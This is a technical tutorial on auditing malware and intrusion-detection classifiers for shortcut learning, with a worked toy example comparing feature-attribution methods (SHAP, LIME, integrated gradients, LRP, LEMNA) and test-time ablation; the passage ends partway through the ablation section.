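# Auditing malware and intrusion detectors for shortcuts with feature attribution and ablation

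## Shortcuts in security classifiers and what an audit looks for

Malware detectors sort programs into harmful and harmless ones, and network intrusion detectors do the same for traffic. Many are classifiers, which developers build by collecting examples, labeling each one malicious or benign, and letting a learning algorithm find a rule that separates the two groups. If most of the malicious examples share a feature that comes only from how the developers collected them, the algorithm may learn that feature and little about attacks, and the rule can still score very well on test data. An audit for shortcuts tries to determine whether this has happened in a particular detector. Auditors rely mainly on feature attribution, which assigns each part of the input a share of the detector's decision, and on ablation, which removes parts of the input and measures how much worse the detector performs.

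### What a detector receives and returns

A trained classifier takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, which its developers read as the probability that the input is malicious. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The classifier has no information about the app, file or connection beyond the features its developers chose to include.

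For Android apps, the list often consists of yes-or-no properties. The detector's developers unpack the app and record, as a one or a zero, whether it requests a given permission, calls a given system function or contains a given web address. DREBIN, an Android detector that researchers often use as a baseline, works this way.

Detectors for Windows programs can skip this preparation and read the file byte by byte. Windows stores programs in the Portable Executable (PE) format. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) describes the format's layout as follows.

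| Part of the file | What it holds |
|---|---|
| DOS header and stub | A small valid DOS program, there only for backward compatibility |
| PE header and optional header | The information Windows needs to store and load the program |
| Section table | The location of each section |
| Sections | The content of the program; the section named .text holds the compiled code |
| Slack bytes | Unused space between sections, which appears because the compiler has to align them |
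| Overlay | Anything that follows the last section; the format does not forbid such additions |

A raw-byte detector first replaces each byte with a short vector of numbers (eight in MalConv, a well-known detector of this type). Convolutional layers then detect patterns among neighbouring bytes, pooling layers condense the results, and a final layer turns them into a probability. MalConv cuts files off at one megabyte, so a large program gives it about a million inputs that no human selected.

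Intrusion detectors commonly work on flow records, each of which is one row summarising a network connection. *SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a review of explanation methods in computer security, lists the fields in CTU-13, a public collection of botnet traffic: start time, duration, protocol, direction, source and destination port, connection state, two type-of-service fields, and counts of packets, bytes and bytes from the source. Newer collections have many more columns. Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, worked with 81 usable features per flow. Six of these identify the hosts, two are ports, 12 describe the application and protocol, six are timestamps, and the other 55 describe how the traffic behaved, for example its volume, packet sizes and the gaps between packets. Most of those 55 are engineered features, meaning someone designed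 a rule to compute them from the raw packets.

### Shortcuts, spurious features and artifacts

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022), a survey of common mistakes, gives the standard account of shortcuts in security classifiers. Its example is an intrusion detector whose training data contain many attacks from one region of the network. The detector may learn to recognise that region's IP addresses instead of learning what an attack looks like.

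In this example, the artifact is the concentration of attacks in one address range. An artifact is a trace of how people collected, generated or processed the data that happens to correlate with the label. The source address is the spurious feature, an input column that predicts the label in this dataset but that nobody expects to predict it in deployment. The shortcut is the rule "traffic from this range is an attack". Artifacts and spurious features are properties of the data, while a shortcut is a property of a trained model, so a dataset can contain many artifacts that a given model ignores. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a general survey, likewise uses the term "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on the spurious correlation.

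Roy and Minu found an almost exact match for the address example in a recent benchmark of 3.6 million flow records of traffic from internet-connected devices. In six of the seven attack categories, 677,429 of 680,865 attack flows (99.5%) came from a single machine. The seventh category, in which the attacker intercepts other machines' traffic, involved many addresses.

Researchers have since raised the same concern about large language models. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a study of pitfalls in security research that uses these models, mentions vulnerability detectors that could not distinguish a vulnerable function from its patched version.

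### Why a held-out test set does not expose a shortcut

Developers usually shuffle their data, train on one part (often 80%) and test on the rest. This catches a model that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut, because the shuffle spreads the artifact evenly over both parts.

A rule that flags every flow from the attacking machine in Roy and Minu's benchmark, and no others, would catch about 99.5% of the attacks in those six categories in a random test portion. Its false alarms would depend on how much harmless traffic the same machine sent. On a network where that address belongs to a printer, the rule would catch no attacks and would flag the printer's traffic.

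*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the general argument, using a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A network could solve this task in at least three ways: by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three do well on new pictures with the same arrangement, so a score on such pictures can't show which one the network uses. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position.

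More test data of the same kind would not have helped. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of the error rate on data like the collected data, but a buyer cares about the error rate on other data.

Stricter splits help somewhat. Roy and Minu compared random splitting with a split by capture session, in which all flows from one recording go either to training or to testing. Random splitting inflated recall, the share of attacks that the detector catches, by up to 14%. But even under the session split, the training and test data come from the same laboratory. The same machine launched most of the attacks in every session, and the experimenters ran each type of attack in a separate period. Roy and Minu also measured macro-F1, which averages performance on attacks and on benign traffic and penalises both misses and false alarms. Adding the six raw timestamps to the 55 behavioural features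 raised the macro-F1 of LightGBM, a method that builds decision trees, from 92.58% to 99.28% under the session split, because the model used the date to recognise attacks.

A test score alone can expose a shortcut only if the test data comes from a setting where the coincidence no longer holds, such as another network with a different attacking machine. Auditors often have no such data, so they look at the features.

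### Spurious for which purpose, and where

Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the detector is for. Arp and colleagues point out that a correlation that is spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another. They advise developers to define the objective first and then check whether what the model has learned fits that objective.

The market an Android app came from can be a fair signal or a shortcut, depending on the detector's purpose. Arp and colleagues found that a carelessly assembled dataset tends to draw its benign apps from Google Play and its malware from Chinese markets. If some markets do carry more malware, the market of origin is a fair risk signal for a product that warns users about risky downloads. For a detector meant to recognise malicious behaviour, it is a shortcut, and it makes the detector more likely to miss malware on Google Play because the benign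 apps in its training data came from there.

*Navigating Shortcuts* distinguishes spurious correlations that exist in the world from those introduced by sampling. A correlation with the market of origin can be both, since markets may differ in how much malware they carry and researchers may exaggerate the difference by taking each class from a different store. Relying on the part that comes from sampling is hard to defend in any product. Whether a detector may use the real difference between markets is a product decision that dataset statistics can't settle.

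Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on where the detector will be used. In CTU-13 the infected machines used only a small set of source ports, so the source port predicts the label. Nadeem and colleagues say that the source port and the start time are "perfectly valid features" as long as the test data also come from CTU-13. They call them spurious because real traffic will not repeat those patterns, since operating systems assign source ports more or less arbitrarily and start times never recur. Geirhos and colleagues likewise concede that the intended solution in machine learning generally is "in the eye of the beholder". An auditor therefore needs a written statement of what the detector should recognise, and on which networks or devices, before judging any list of important features.

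### The audit in four steps

With that statement in hand, an audit usually runs like this:

1. Attribute. The auditor takes a sample of inputs and computes, for each prediction, a score for every feature's share in it. SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients are common methods for this.
2. Aggregate. The auditor averages the scores over the sample to get a global ranking of features. The average normally uses absolute values, since otherwise a feature that pushes some flows towards "malicious" and others towards "benign" could cancel itself out.
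3. Judge. Someone who knows the field goes through the top of the ranking and asks of each feature whether it has any business predicting an attack.
4. Ablate. The auditor removes the suspect features and measures how far performance falls. Test-time ablation removes or replaces them in the test data and keeps the trained model as it is. Retraining ablation removes them from the training data too and trains a new model.

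Nadeem and colleagues followed this sequence on CTU-13. They explained a tree-based detector's predictions for 140 test flows and found that it relied most on the destination port, source port and start time. They kept the destination port because it usually indicates which service a machine is contacting. They removed the source port and start time for the reasons above and retrained the detector.

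A sample of 140 is small for a dataset of about 66 million flows, and it deliberately included 40 flows that the detector had misclassified. A global ranking depends on the sample used to compute it, so a different mix of flows could produce a different order. This probably mattered little with only 12 features, two of them obviously suspicious, but it could matter a good deal for a detector that uses thousands of app properties.

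Ranking raw byte positions by their attribution across programs would not be very informative, because the byte at position 40,000 may be code in one program and slack space in the next. Perasso and colleagues instead add up the attribution within each region of the PE file. They judge the DOS header, slack bytes and overlay irrelevant to detection and expect the code section to matter most.

Software cannot do the third step, and experts can disagree about it. Perasso and colleagues note that the loose spaces in the PE format give malware developers room to work. If an attacker has put something there, those bytes may be real evidence that the file is malicious, even though a detector has no good reason to respond to ordinary padding.

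### What the model uses and what the data allow

An auditor can ask what a particular model uses, or what any model trained on the data could use. The answers can differ, but the questions are easy to confuse because the same tools seem to address both.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the distinction precisely. Model-based predictive power is how much a set of features improves the accuracy of one trained model. Universal predictive power is how much those features could improve the accuracy of the best possible model. The two can coincide when the trained model is optimal, which may explain why people often treat them as the same. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) makes the same distinction in terms of who is asking. An engineer wants to understand a specific model, whereas a scientist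 may care only about the data and treat the model as a tool for studying them.

A detector might recognise the attacking machine by its IP address and ignore its MAC address (the identifier of its network card), which is also in the flow records. If the auditor scrambles the IP addresses in the test data, performance drops sharply because the model depends on them. If the auditor instead deletes the IP column and retrains, performance hardly changes because the new model uses the MAC address. Both results are correct, since scrambling tests what the trained model depends on, while retraining tests whether the remaining data still identify the machine.

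Roy and Minu ran the second sort of experiment, training a new model for each set of features. When they removed all six host identifiers, including MAC addresses, LightGBM's score fell from 88.36% to 88.07%. This shows that the other 69 features were enough for a new model to do about as well. The 99.5% concentration could still have led the original model to rely heavily on the attacker's address. Finding out would require attributing its predictions or altering the addresses in its test data.

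Someone about to install a detector needs an audit of that detector. For someone about to train a new one on the same data, a clean audit of an earlier model is weak reassurance, because the new model may use shortcuts in the data that the earlier one did not. In Roy and Minu's study, timestamps raised the score of the tree-based LightGBM by almost seven points, but a linear classifier scored 90.62% with or without them, because the attacks fell in scattered periods that a single linear boundary cannot separate from the rest. An auditor who had examined only the linear model could easily have judged the timestamps harmless.

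## How attribution methods assign credit to features

An audit begins by assigning each feature a share of the credit for a single prediction. Attribution methods agree on simple models but differ when features interact, because part of the score then appears only when two features occur together.

A small invented detector makes this concrete. It looks at two properties of a flow. The first, p, is 1 if the source port lies in the range that the laboratory's attack machine used and 0 otherwise. The second, d, is 1 if the connection is long and 0 if it is short. The score is

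f = 3p + d + 2pd

A long connection from the laboratory's port range scores 3 + 1 + 2 = 6, and a short connection from elsewhere scores 0. The port adds 3 points by itself, and the duration adds 1. The other 2 points are added only when both conditions hold, and attribution methods differ mostly in how they divide these 2 points between the two features.

### The sum property

Most methods explain the difference between the score of the input and the score of a reference input. In the example the reference is a flow with p = 0 and d = 0. The attributions φ should then satisfy

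φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = f(x) − f(x′)

where x is the input, x′ is the reference and φᵢ is the attribution of feature i. The two shares in the example should therefore add up to 6 − 0 = 6. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call this property completeness, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, have a close counterpart that they call local accuracy. If the auditor uses a random sample of reference inputs instead of one, the attributions add up to the prediction minus the mean reference prediction, a result that *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) derives.

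This property lets an auditor sum the scores of all timestamp columns and read the total as the timestamps' part of the detector's output. But it doesn't determine how credit is split between features. In the example, shares of 6 and 0 would satisfy it, and so would 3 and 3.

### The weights of a linear model

Without the term 2pd, the detector would be linear and attribution would be easy. Each feature's share is its weight times its distance from the reference, so the port would get 3 and the duration 1. Lundberg and Lee give the version for a reference sample:

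φᵢ = wᵢ (xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

Here wᵢ is the weight and E[xᵢ] is the feature's mean over the sample. The auditor needs only the weights and the means, and the cost is one multiplication per feature. (For the sum property to hold, the constant that goes with these shares has to be the prediction at the mean input. The paper's corollary gives only the model's intercept, which is right when the features average zero.)

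A feature's weight alone is a poor guide to its contribution because the weight depends on the feature's units. If a developer records duration in milliseconds instead of seconds, its weight shrinks by a factor of 1,000 while its contribution stays the same.

With the interaction term, the port's weight depends on the connection's length. The port adds 3 points on a short connection and 5 on a long one.

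### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME to explain any classifier, including one whose internals the auditor can't see. It replaces the classifier with a linear model that only has to be accurate near one input:

1. Describe the input as a list of components that are present or absent, such as the words in a text.
2. Create many altered copies by switching off random subsets of these components.
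3. Run the classifier on every copy and record its score.
4. Give each copy the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
5. Fit a linear model to the scores by weighted least squares, using at most K components. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Flow records contain quantities as well as yes-or-no features, so LIME usually perturbs them by adding random noise to the values. For yes-or-no features, such as an app's permissions, LIME's original scheme only switches off those that are present. It therefore can't give any weight to a missing permission, even if the app looks suspicious because it lacks a common one.

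The example has four possible flows, with scores f(0,0) = 0, f(1,0) = 3, f(0,1) = 1 and f(1,1) = 6, where the first number in brackets is p. If all four count equally, the port's coefficient is the average score with the laboratory port minus the average without it:

- Port: (3 + 6)/2 − (0 + 1)/2 = 4
- Duration: (1 + 6)/2 − (0 + 3)/2 = 2

The intercept is −0.5, so the fitted model predicts 5.5 for a flow that actually scores 6.

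LIME would not normally weight the flows equally. Suppose the explained flow has weight 1, the flows that differ in one feature have weight 1/3, and the flow that differs in both has weight 1/9. The coefficients become 4.5 and 2.5. As the neighbourhood shrinks further, they approach 5 and 3, the drops from switching off each feature alone. Those add up to 8, so LIME does not generally satisfy the sum property. Its output also depends on σ, which has no obviously correct value.

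The time needed to explain a prediction is the number of copies times the time the classifier takes on each. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a prediction of a 1,000-tree forest in under three seconds on a laptop, but explaining a prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, used it to expose a shortcut in a text classifier. The classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. On newly collected web pages about the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not far above guessing. A classifier of the same type, trained after many such words were removed by hand, was less accurate on held-out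 posts (88.6%) but more accurate on the web pages (69.0%).

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to a detector, start from the reference and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, crediting each feature with the change in score at its turn. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. Two features have two orders:

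| Order | Credit to port | Credit to duration |
|---|---|---|
| Port first | f(1,0) − f(0,0) = 3 | f(1,1) − f(1,0) = 3 |
| Duration first | f(1,1) − f(0,1) = 5 | f(0,1) − f(0,0) = 1 |
| Average | 4 | 2 |

Whichever feature comes second gets credit for the whole interaction of 2 points. Averaging over both orders therefore gives each feature half of it, so the port gets 3 + 1 = 4 points and the duration gets 1 + 1 = 2.

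The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where F is the set of all features, the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the score when only the features in S are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In the example it is 1/2 for both subsets.

A trained detector needs a value for every feature, so computing v(S) requires a way to fill in the features outside S. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, usually keeps the actual values of the features in S, fills in the others from a background sample, and averages the detector's scores over that sample. This treats the features as independent. A stricter definition of v(S) draws the missing values only from inputs with the same values for the features in S. The two definitions can give different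 results when features are correlated.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, once the meaning of "absent" is fixed, Shapley values are the only additive attribution with three properties: the sum property, zero attribution for missing features, and consistency. Consistency means that if a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every combination with the others, its attribution must not fall, which matters when an auditor compares two versions of a detector. The theorem does not determine which reference to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) argues that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that the choice of v(S), the value assigned to each subset S of features, is often the most consequential one in Shapley-based methods.

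Security papers sometimes print the Shapley value formula in a form that can mislead. In *Feature Attribution in 5G Intrusion Detection*, Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani (2025) write it with a separate model f_S for every subset of features. Lundberg and Lee use that notation for an older method that retrains the model on each subset. One of the 5G detectors has 478 features, so that method would require training about 10¹⁴⁴ models. SHAP keeps the one trained model and changes only its inputs, so SHAP values describe that model.

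#### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Even with a single model, the exact formula requires scoring every subset of features. The 12 features of CTU-13 have 4,096 subsets, and the 81 features in Roy and Minu's benchmark have about 2.4 × 10²⁴. Scoring each subset also means running the model on the whole background sample.

KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets and works with any model. It fits a linear model much as LIME does, but Lundberg and Lee derived the weights that make the result equal the Shapley values. With M features, a subset containing s of them has weight

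(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

where C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the fitted model must match the detector exactly at both ends. With 12 features, a subset containing one feature weighs about 250 times as much as a subset containing six.

In the example, the fit must equal 0 at the reference and 6 at the explained flow, so the two coefficients must add up to 6. On their own, the flows in between would give 3 for the port and 1 for the duration, which add up to only 4. The least-squares solution splits the missing 2 points evenly, which again gives 4 for the port and 2 for the duration.

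TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for decision trees without listing all subsets of features. This is possible because each path to a leaf tests only a few features, and only those features affect whether an input reaches that leaf. The score of a forest or boosted model is a sum over many trees, so its attributions are the sums of the attributions for each tree. TreeSHAP is therefore the natural choice for detectors built with LightGBM or XGBoost. For boosted trees, the attributions commonly apply to the raw sum before the model converts it into a probability, so a large attribution may correspond to a small change in probability.

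### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when a feature changes slightly. Multiplying each feature's gradient by its distance from the reference gives an attribution for a neural network, but it can count an interaction between features twice. For the example flow, the port's gradient is 3 + 2d = 5 and the duration's is 1 + 2p = 3. The attributions sum to 8 because each includes the full interaction.

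Gradients can also miss a feature completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit for raising the output from 0 to 1. The same problem can occur when a malware detector outputs a probability close to 1, because a small change to the file barely changes that probability.

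Integrated gradients avoids this by collecting gradients along the whole way from the reference to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, and the path between them is a straight line. In the example, p and d both equal α along this line:

- Port: ∫₀¹ (3 + 2α) dα = 3 + 1 = 4
- Duration: ∫₀¹ (1 + 2α) dα = 1 + 1 = 2

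Software approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. If it takes the gradient at the end of each step, the example gives 4 + 1/m for the port and 2 + 1/m for the duration. One step gives the plain gradient result of 5 and 3, and 50 steps give 4.02 and 2.02. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, but they needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation model. They recommend checking the sum property for each explanation and adding steps if the total is off.

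Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because the example is simple. They differ in a case from Sundararajan and colleagues, where the score is the smaller of two features, the reference is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Along the straight line from the reference to the input, the first feature is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the whole score of 1. Shapley values give each feature 1/2, since the score stays at zero until both have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

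The method needs a model with useful gradients, so it doesn't work on ordinary decision trees. But the number of gradient calculations does not grow with the number of features. Perasso and colleagues used 50 gradient calculations per program on MalConv. Following one Shapley order through MalConv's million input bytes would take about a million runs of the model.

Byte values are labels, not quantities, so a path from byte 10 to byte 200 has no meaning. For a detector like MalConv, the path has to run through the network's byte embeddings, and each byte's attribution combines the scores of its embedding's components.

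### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's final score and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the input features. The share of the score that a unit receives is called its relevance. In the basic rule, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each contributed to the unit's value. If a unit with value 4 got 3 from one input and 1 from another, it sends three quarters of its relevance to the first and one quarter to the second. The auditor needs the network's weights and the values of all its units for the sample being explained. LRP takes roughly one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

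The auditor does not choose a reference input for LRP. Lundberg and Lee describe LRP as equivalent to DeepLIFT, a related backward method, with every unit's reference value set to zero.

Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks can compute the same function and still get different attributions from LRP. The port-and-duration detector shows how. Its interaction pd equals the smaller of p and d when both are 0 or 1, and a network can compute the smaller of two numbers in two ways. With ReLU, the standard function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone, the two versions are

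- Network A: 5p + d − 2 ReLU(p − d)
- Network B: 3p + 3d − 2 ReLU(d − p)

Networks A and B give the same output on every input, including a score of 6 on the example flow. The ReLU unit outputs zero on this flow in both networks, so LRP passes no relevance back through it. LRP credits the port with 5 and the duration with 1 in network A, but credits each with 3 in network B. An auditor would see the port as dominant in A and as no more important than the duration in B. Shapley values depend only on the outputs, so they are 4 for the port and 2 for the duration in both networks.

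Training can arrive at either version by chance, so auditors who use LRP would do well to repeat the analysis on several networks trained from different starting points. They also need to record which LRP variant they used, because variants divide relevance by different rules.

### LEMNA

Guo, Mu and colleagues (2018) built LEMNA for security models. They objected to LIME's assumptions that the classifier is roughly linear around the input and that features act independently. Neither assumption is safe for a network that reads machine code, where the meaning of a byte depends on its neighbours.

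LEMNA starts as LIME does, by switching off random subsets of features and recording the classifier's scores. It then fits a mixture of K linear models instead of one:

y = Σ πₖ (βₖx + εₖ)

Here βₖ is the set of coefficients of the k-th linear model, πₖ is that model's share in the mixture and εₖ is its error. LEMNA fits the mixture by alternately assigning the altered copies to the linear models and refitting each model to its copies, until the estimates converge. It then picks the linear model that best fits the area around the explained input and ranks the features by that model's coefficients.

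The second addition is a constraint known as the fused lasso. It limits the total difference between the coefficients of neighbouring features:

Σ |βₖⱼ − βₖ₍ⱼ₋₁₎| ≤ S

A small S pushes neighbouring features towards equal coefficients, so they enter the explanation as a group. This makes sense for a sequence of bytes, but the column order in a table of flow features is arbitrary. If port and duration were adjacent in the example and S were close to zero, a single linear model would have to give them the same coefficient. The best fit would be 3 for each, and the explanation would no longer show that port has the larger role.

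Guo and colleagues set LEMNA's limit S to 0.0001 for a network that finds where functions begin in machine code, and loosened it to 10,000 for a PDF malware classifier because its 135 features are largely independent. The looser limit can hardly have restricted anything, so for the PDF classifier LEMNA was in effect a mixture of linear models. They used six linear models and 500 altered copies of the input, and each explanation took about ten seconds.

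Guo and colleagues report that LEMNA's explanations matched the classifiers much better than LIME's did. Both methods used 500 perturbed copies of each input, but Ribeiro and colleagues had used 15,000 in their own experiments with LIME. Some of LIME's disadvantage may come from the smaller sample.

### One flow, several answers

The port and duration shares for the same flow, with reference (0, 0) where the method uses one, are as follows.

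| Method | Port | Duration | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| LIME, with weights 1, 1/3 and 1/9 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 7 |
| Unweighted linear fit | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Shapley values | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Integrated gradients | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| LRP, network A | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| LRP, network B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| One linear model with LEMNA's constraint, S near zero | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The unweighted fit matches the Shapley values only because there are two features. Suppose a detector scores 1 when three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise. Shapley values and integrated gradients give each condition 1/3, but the unweighted fit gives each 1/4, leaving a quarter of the score unassigned.

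The port ranks first or ties for first in every row, so an auditor would probably have noticed it with any of these methods. When dozens of features have similar shares, such differences between methods can change the ranking, which is one reason methods disagree on real detectors.

The methods also differ in speed. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) timed modified versions of four of them on intrusion detectors. On average, an explanation took 6.7 milliseconds with DeepLIFT, 54.6 with integrated gradients, about 1,700 with LIME, and between about 250 and 2,000 with SHAP, depending on the setting. The paper doesn't report the hardware, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times. At LIME's speed, explaining 5,000 flows one after another would take more than two hours.

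### Why the reference input matters

An attribution explains why a flow's score differs from the score of a chosen reference. If the reference is a typical benign flow, the attribution explains why the flow scored higher than harmless traffic. Using another attack as the reference instead explains the difference in score between the two attacks.

Suppose that in the laboratory's data every attack comes from the suspicious port range and no benign flow does, that half the connections in each class are long, and that the classes are equally large. The example flow then has these Shapley values:

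| Reference | Mean reference score | Port | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (p = 0, d = 0) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Sample of benign traffic | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| Mean of all traffic (p = ½, d = ½) | 2.5 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| Sample of attack traffic | 4.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

In the second row, the port's credit of 4.5 is the average of 4 against a short benign flow and the full 5 against a long one. In the last row, the port gets no credit because every attack in the sample has the same port property as the explained flow. The detector is the same in all four rows. An auditor who drew the background from attacks alone would miss the shortcut, so benign traffic is usually the better choice for this purpose.

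An all-zero reference is a common default for neural networks, but it isn't necessarily neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a reference that the model scores near zero and that contains no signal. A black image meets both conditions for many image classifiers. A flow record full of zeros describes a connection with no packets and no duration, which a detector may well flag as suspicious. The auditor can check this by running the detector on the record. The mean of all traffic has a different weakness, which is that it may not resemble any flow that could occur.

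For raw-byte malware detectors, Perasso and colleagues used an empty file as the reference, filling the whole input with the special symbol that marks padding. Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's average gradient by the difference between the feature's values in the input and the reference, so any feature with the same value in both gets exactly zero credit. The padding after the end of a short program always matches the empty file, so it would get zero credit even if the detector had learned that short files tend to be malicious. Similarly, a zero reference for flow records gives no credit to a count of zero, even if the detector relies on that count being zero.

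El-Mahmoud and colleagues used as their reference a real training flow that the detector scored near the boundary between benign and malicious, so the attributions explain why another flow's score differs from that of a borderline case. With this reference, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT ranked features almost identically on three of four datasets, with rank correlations above 0.91. The average over all pairs of configurations was only about 0.26 to 0.31. The shared reference probably contributed to the agreement, but the two methods are also mathematically similar and were applied to the same network, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reference.

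### From single predictions to a global ranking

The usual global ranking orders features by their average absolute attribution over n inputs:

Iⱼ = (1/n) Σ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|

El-Mahmoud and colleagues ranked features this way over 5,000 flows per dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues proposed a variant for text that takes the square root of the summed absolute weights, which narrows the gap in scores between frequent and rare words.

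Averaging the absolute values of a feature's attributions stops positive and negative ones from cancelling out, but it hides the direction of the feature's effect. With mean traffic as the reference, the port's attribution in the example is 2.25 or 1.75 for flows from the laboratory's range and −2.25 or −1.75 for the others. Over the balanced traffic, the plain average is zero and the average of the absolute values is 2. Neither average shows which port values raise the score, which an auditor needs to know to describe the shortcut. A plot of the attribution against the feature's value shows this.

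An average can also hide differences between groups of inputs. Perasso and colleagues found that slack bytes, which are empty space in a program file, received about 26% of MalConv's squared attribution for benign programs and 9% for malware. With equal numbers of each, the pooled figure would be about 17%, which would hide evidence that the detector may be using empty space as a sign that a program is harmless.

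Rare cues are the easiest to miss when attributions are averaged over all flows. A feature that adds 5 points to the score of one flow in 1,000 and nothing to the rest has an average attribution of 0.005. A feature that shifts every score by 0.1 has an average 20 times as large, so it ranks higher even though it may never change a verdict. If the rare flows are all the examples of one type of attack, the detector could rely entirely on the first feature as a shortcut for that type, yet the feature would rank near the bottom.

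To address the limits of a single list, Ribeiro and colleagues show the auditor a small set of complete explanations. Their procedure, SP-LIME, repeatedly adds the input whose explanation covers the most important features not yet covered, which avoids repetitive explanations. It still measures importance over the whole sample, so it may miss a very rare cue. Ranking features separately for each attack type addresses this more directly. The auditor can also sort the inputs by the attribution of one feature and inspect those at the top, which would immediately bring up the one flow in 1,000, but only if the auditor already suspects that feature.

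## How ablation measures reliance on a feature

Ablation directly measures how many attacks a detector would miss without a given feature. The auditor removes the feature and compares the detector's performance before and after. A global ranking does not measure this, because a high rank means only that the feature received large shares of the detector's scores.

### Test-time ablation

In test-time ablation the auditor changes one feature in the test data and runs the same trained detector again. The performance drop for feature j is

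Δtest(j) = (1/n) Σ [ L(yᵢ, f(x̃ᵢ)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) ]

where f is the detector, yᵢ is the true label of flow i, and x̃ᵢ is flow i with feature j replaced. The loss L measures how wrong a prediction is. If L is 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a correct one, Δtest is the rise in the error rate.

There are three common ways to replace the feature:

- Deletion sets it to a fixed value that stands for absence, usually zero.
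- Mean replacement sets it to its average over the data.
- Permutation shuffles the column, so that each flow receives the value of another flow chosen at random. The column keeps the same values overall but loses its connection to the labels.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) traces permutation importance to Leo Breiman's 2001 work on random forests. The importance score varies with the shuffle, so auditors repeat the shuffle and average the scores.

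The port-and-duration detector, f = 3p + d + 2pd, shows how the choice of replacement affects an ablation result. In the laboratory data from the previous section, every attack and no benign flow comes from the suspicious port range, half the connections in each class are long, and the classes are equally large. If the detector raises an alarm above a score of 2, it makes no mistakes on these data.

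| Port in the test data | Attacks caught | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Set to 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Set to the mean, ½ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Permuted (average) | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Setting the port to zero and setting it to ½ both lower accuracy by 50 points, so an auditor who reports only accuracy would miss that the detector fails in different ways. With the port at zero, no flow scores above 1, so the detector never raises an alarm. With the port at ½, it flags every long connection, harmless or not.

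The drop can also depend on what replaces the feature's values. Hooker and Mentch prove that permuting a feature of a linear model fitted by least squares raises the total squared error on the training data by an average of 2wⱼ² Σ(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)², where wⱼ is the feature's weight and x̄ⱼ its mean. Replacing every value with the mean raises the error by exactly half as much, because the squared difference between two random values from a column is, on average, twice the squared difference between one value and the mean. Replacement can also increase the drop by producing flows that no network would send.

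Auditors can apply the same idea to a single prediction. Nadeem and colleagues took a benign flow that their botnet detector scored as malicious with 65% probability and moved its start time back four weeks. The detector then scored it as benign with 94% probability. Only the start time had changed, so the detector was using the date.

### Why the drops do not add up

The long connection from the laboratory's port range scores 6. Setting only p to 0 lowers the score by 5 points, and setting only d to 0 lowers it by 3. As with gradient times input, these drops add up to 8 because both include the interaction 2pd. Setting both features to 0 together lowers the score by 6.

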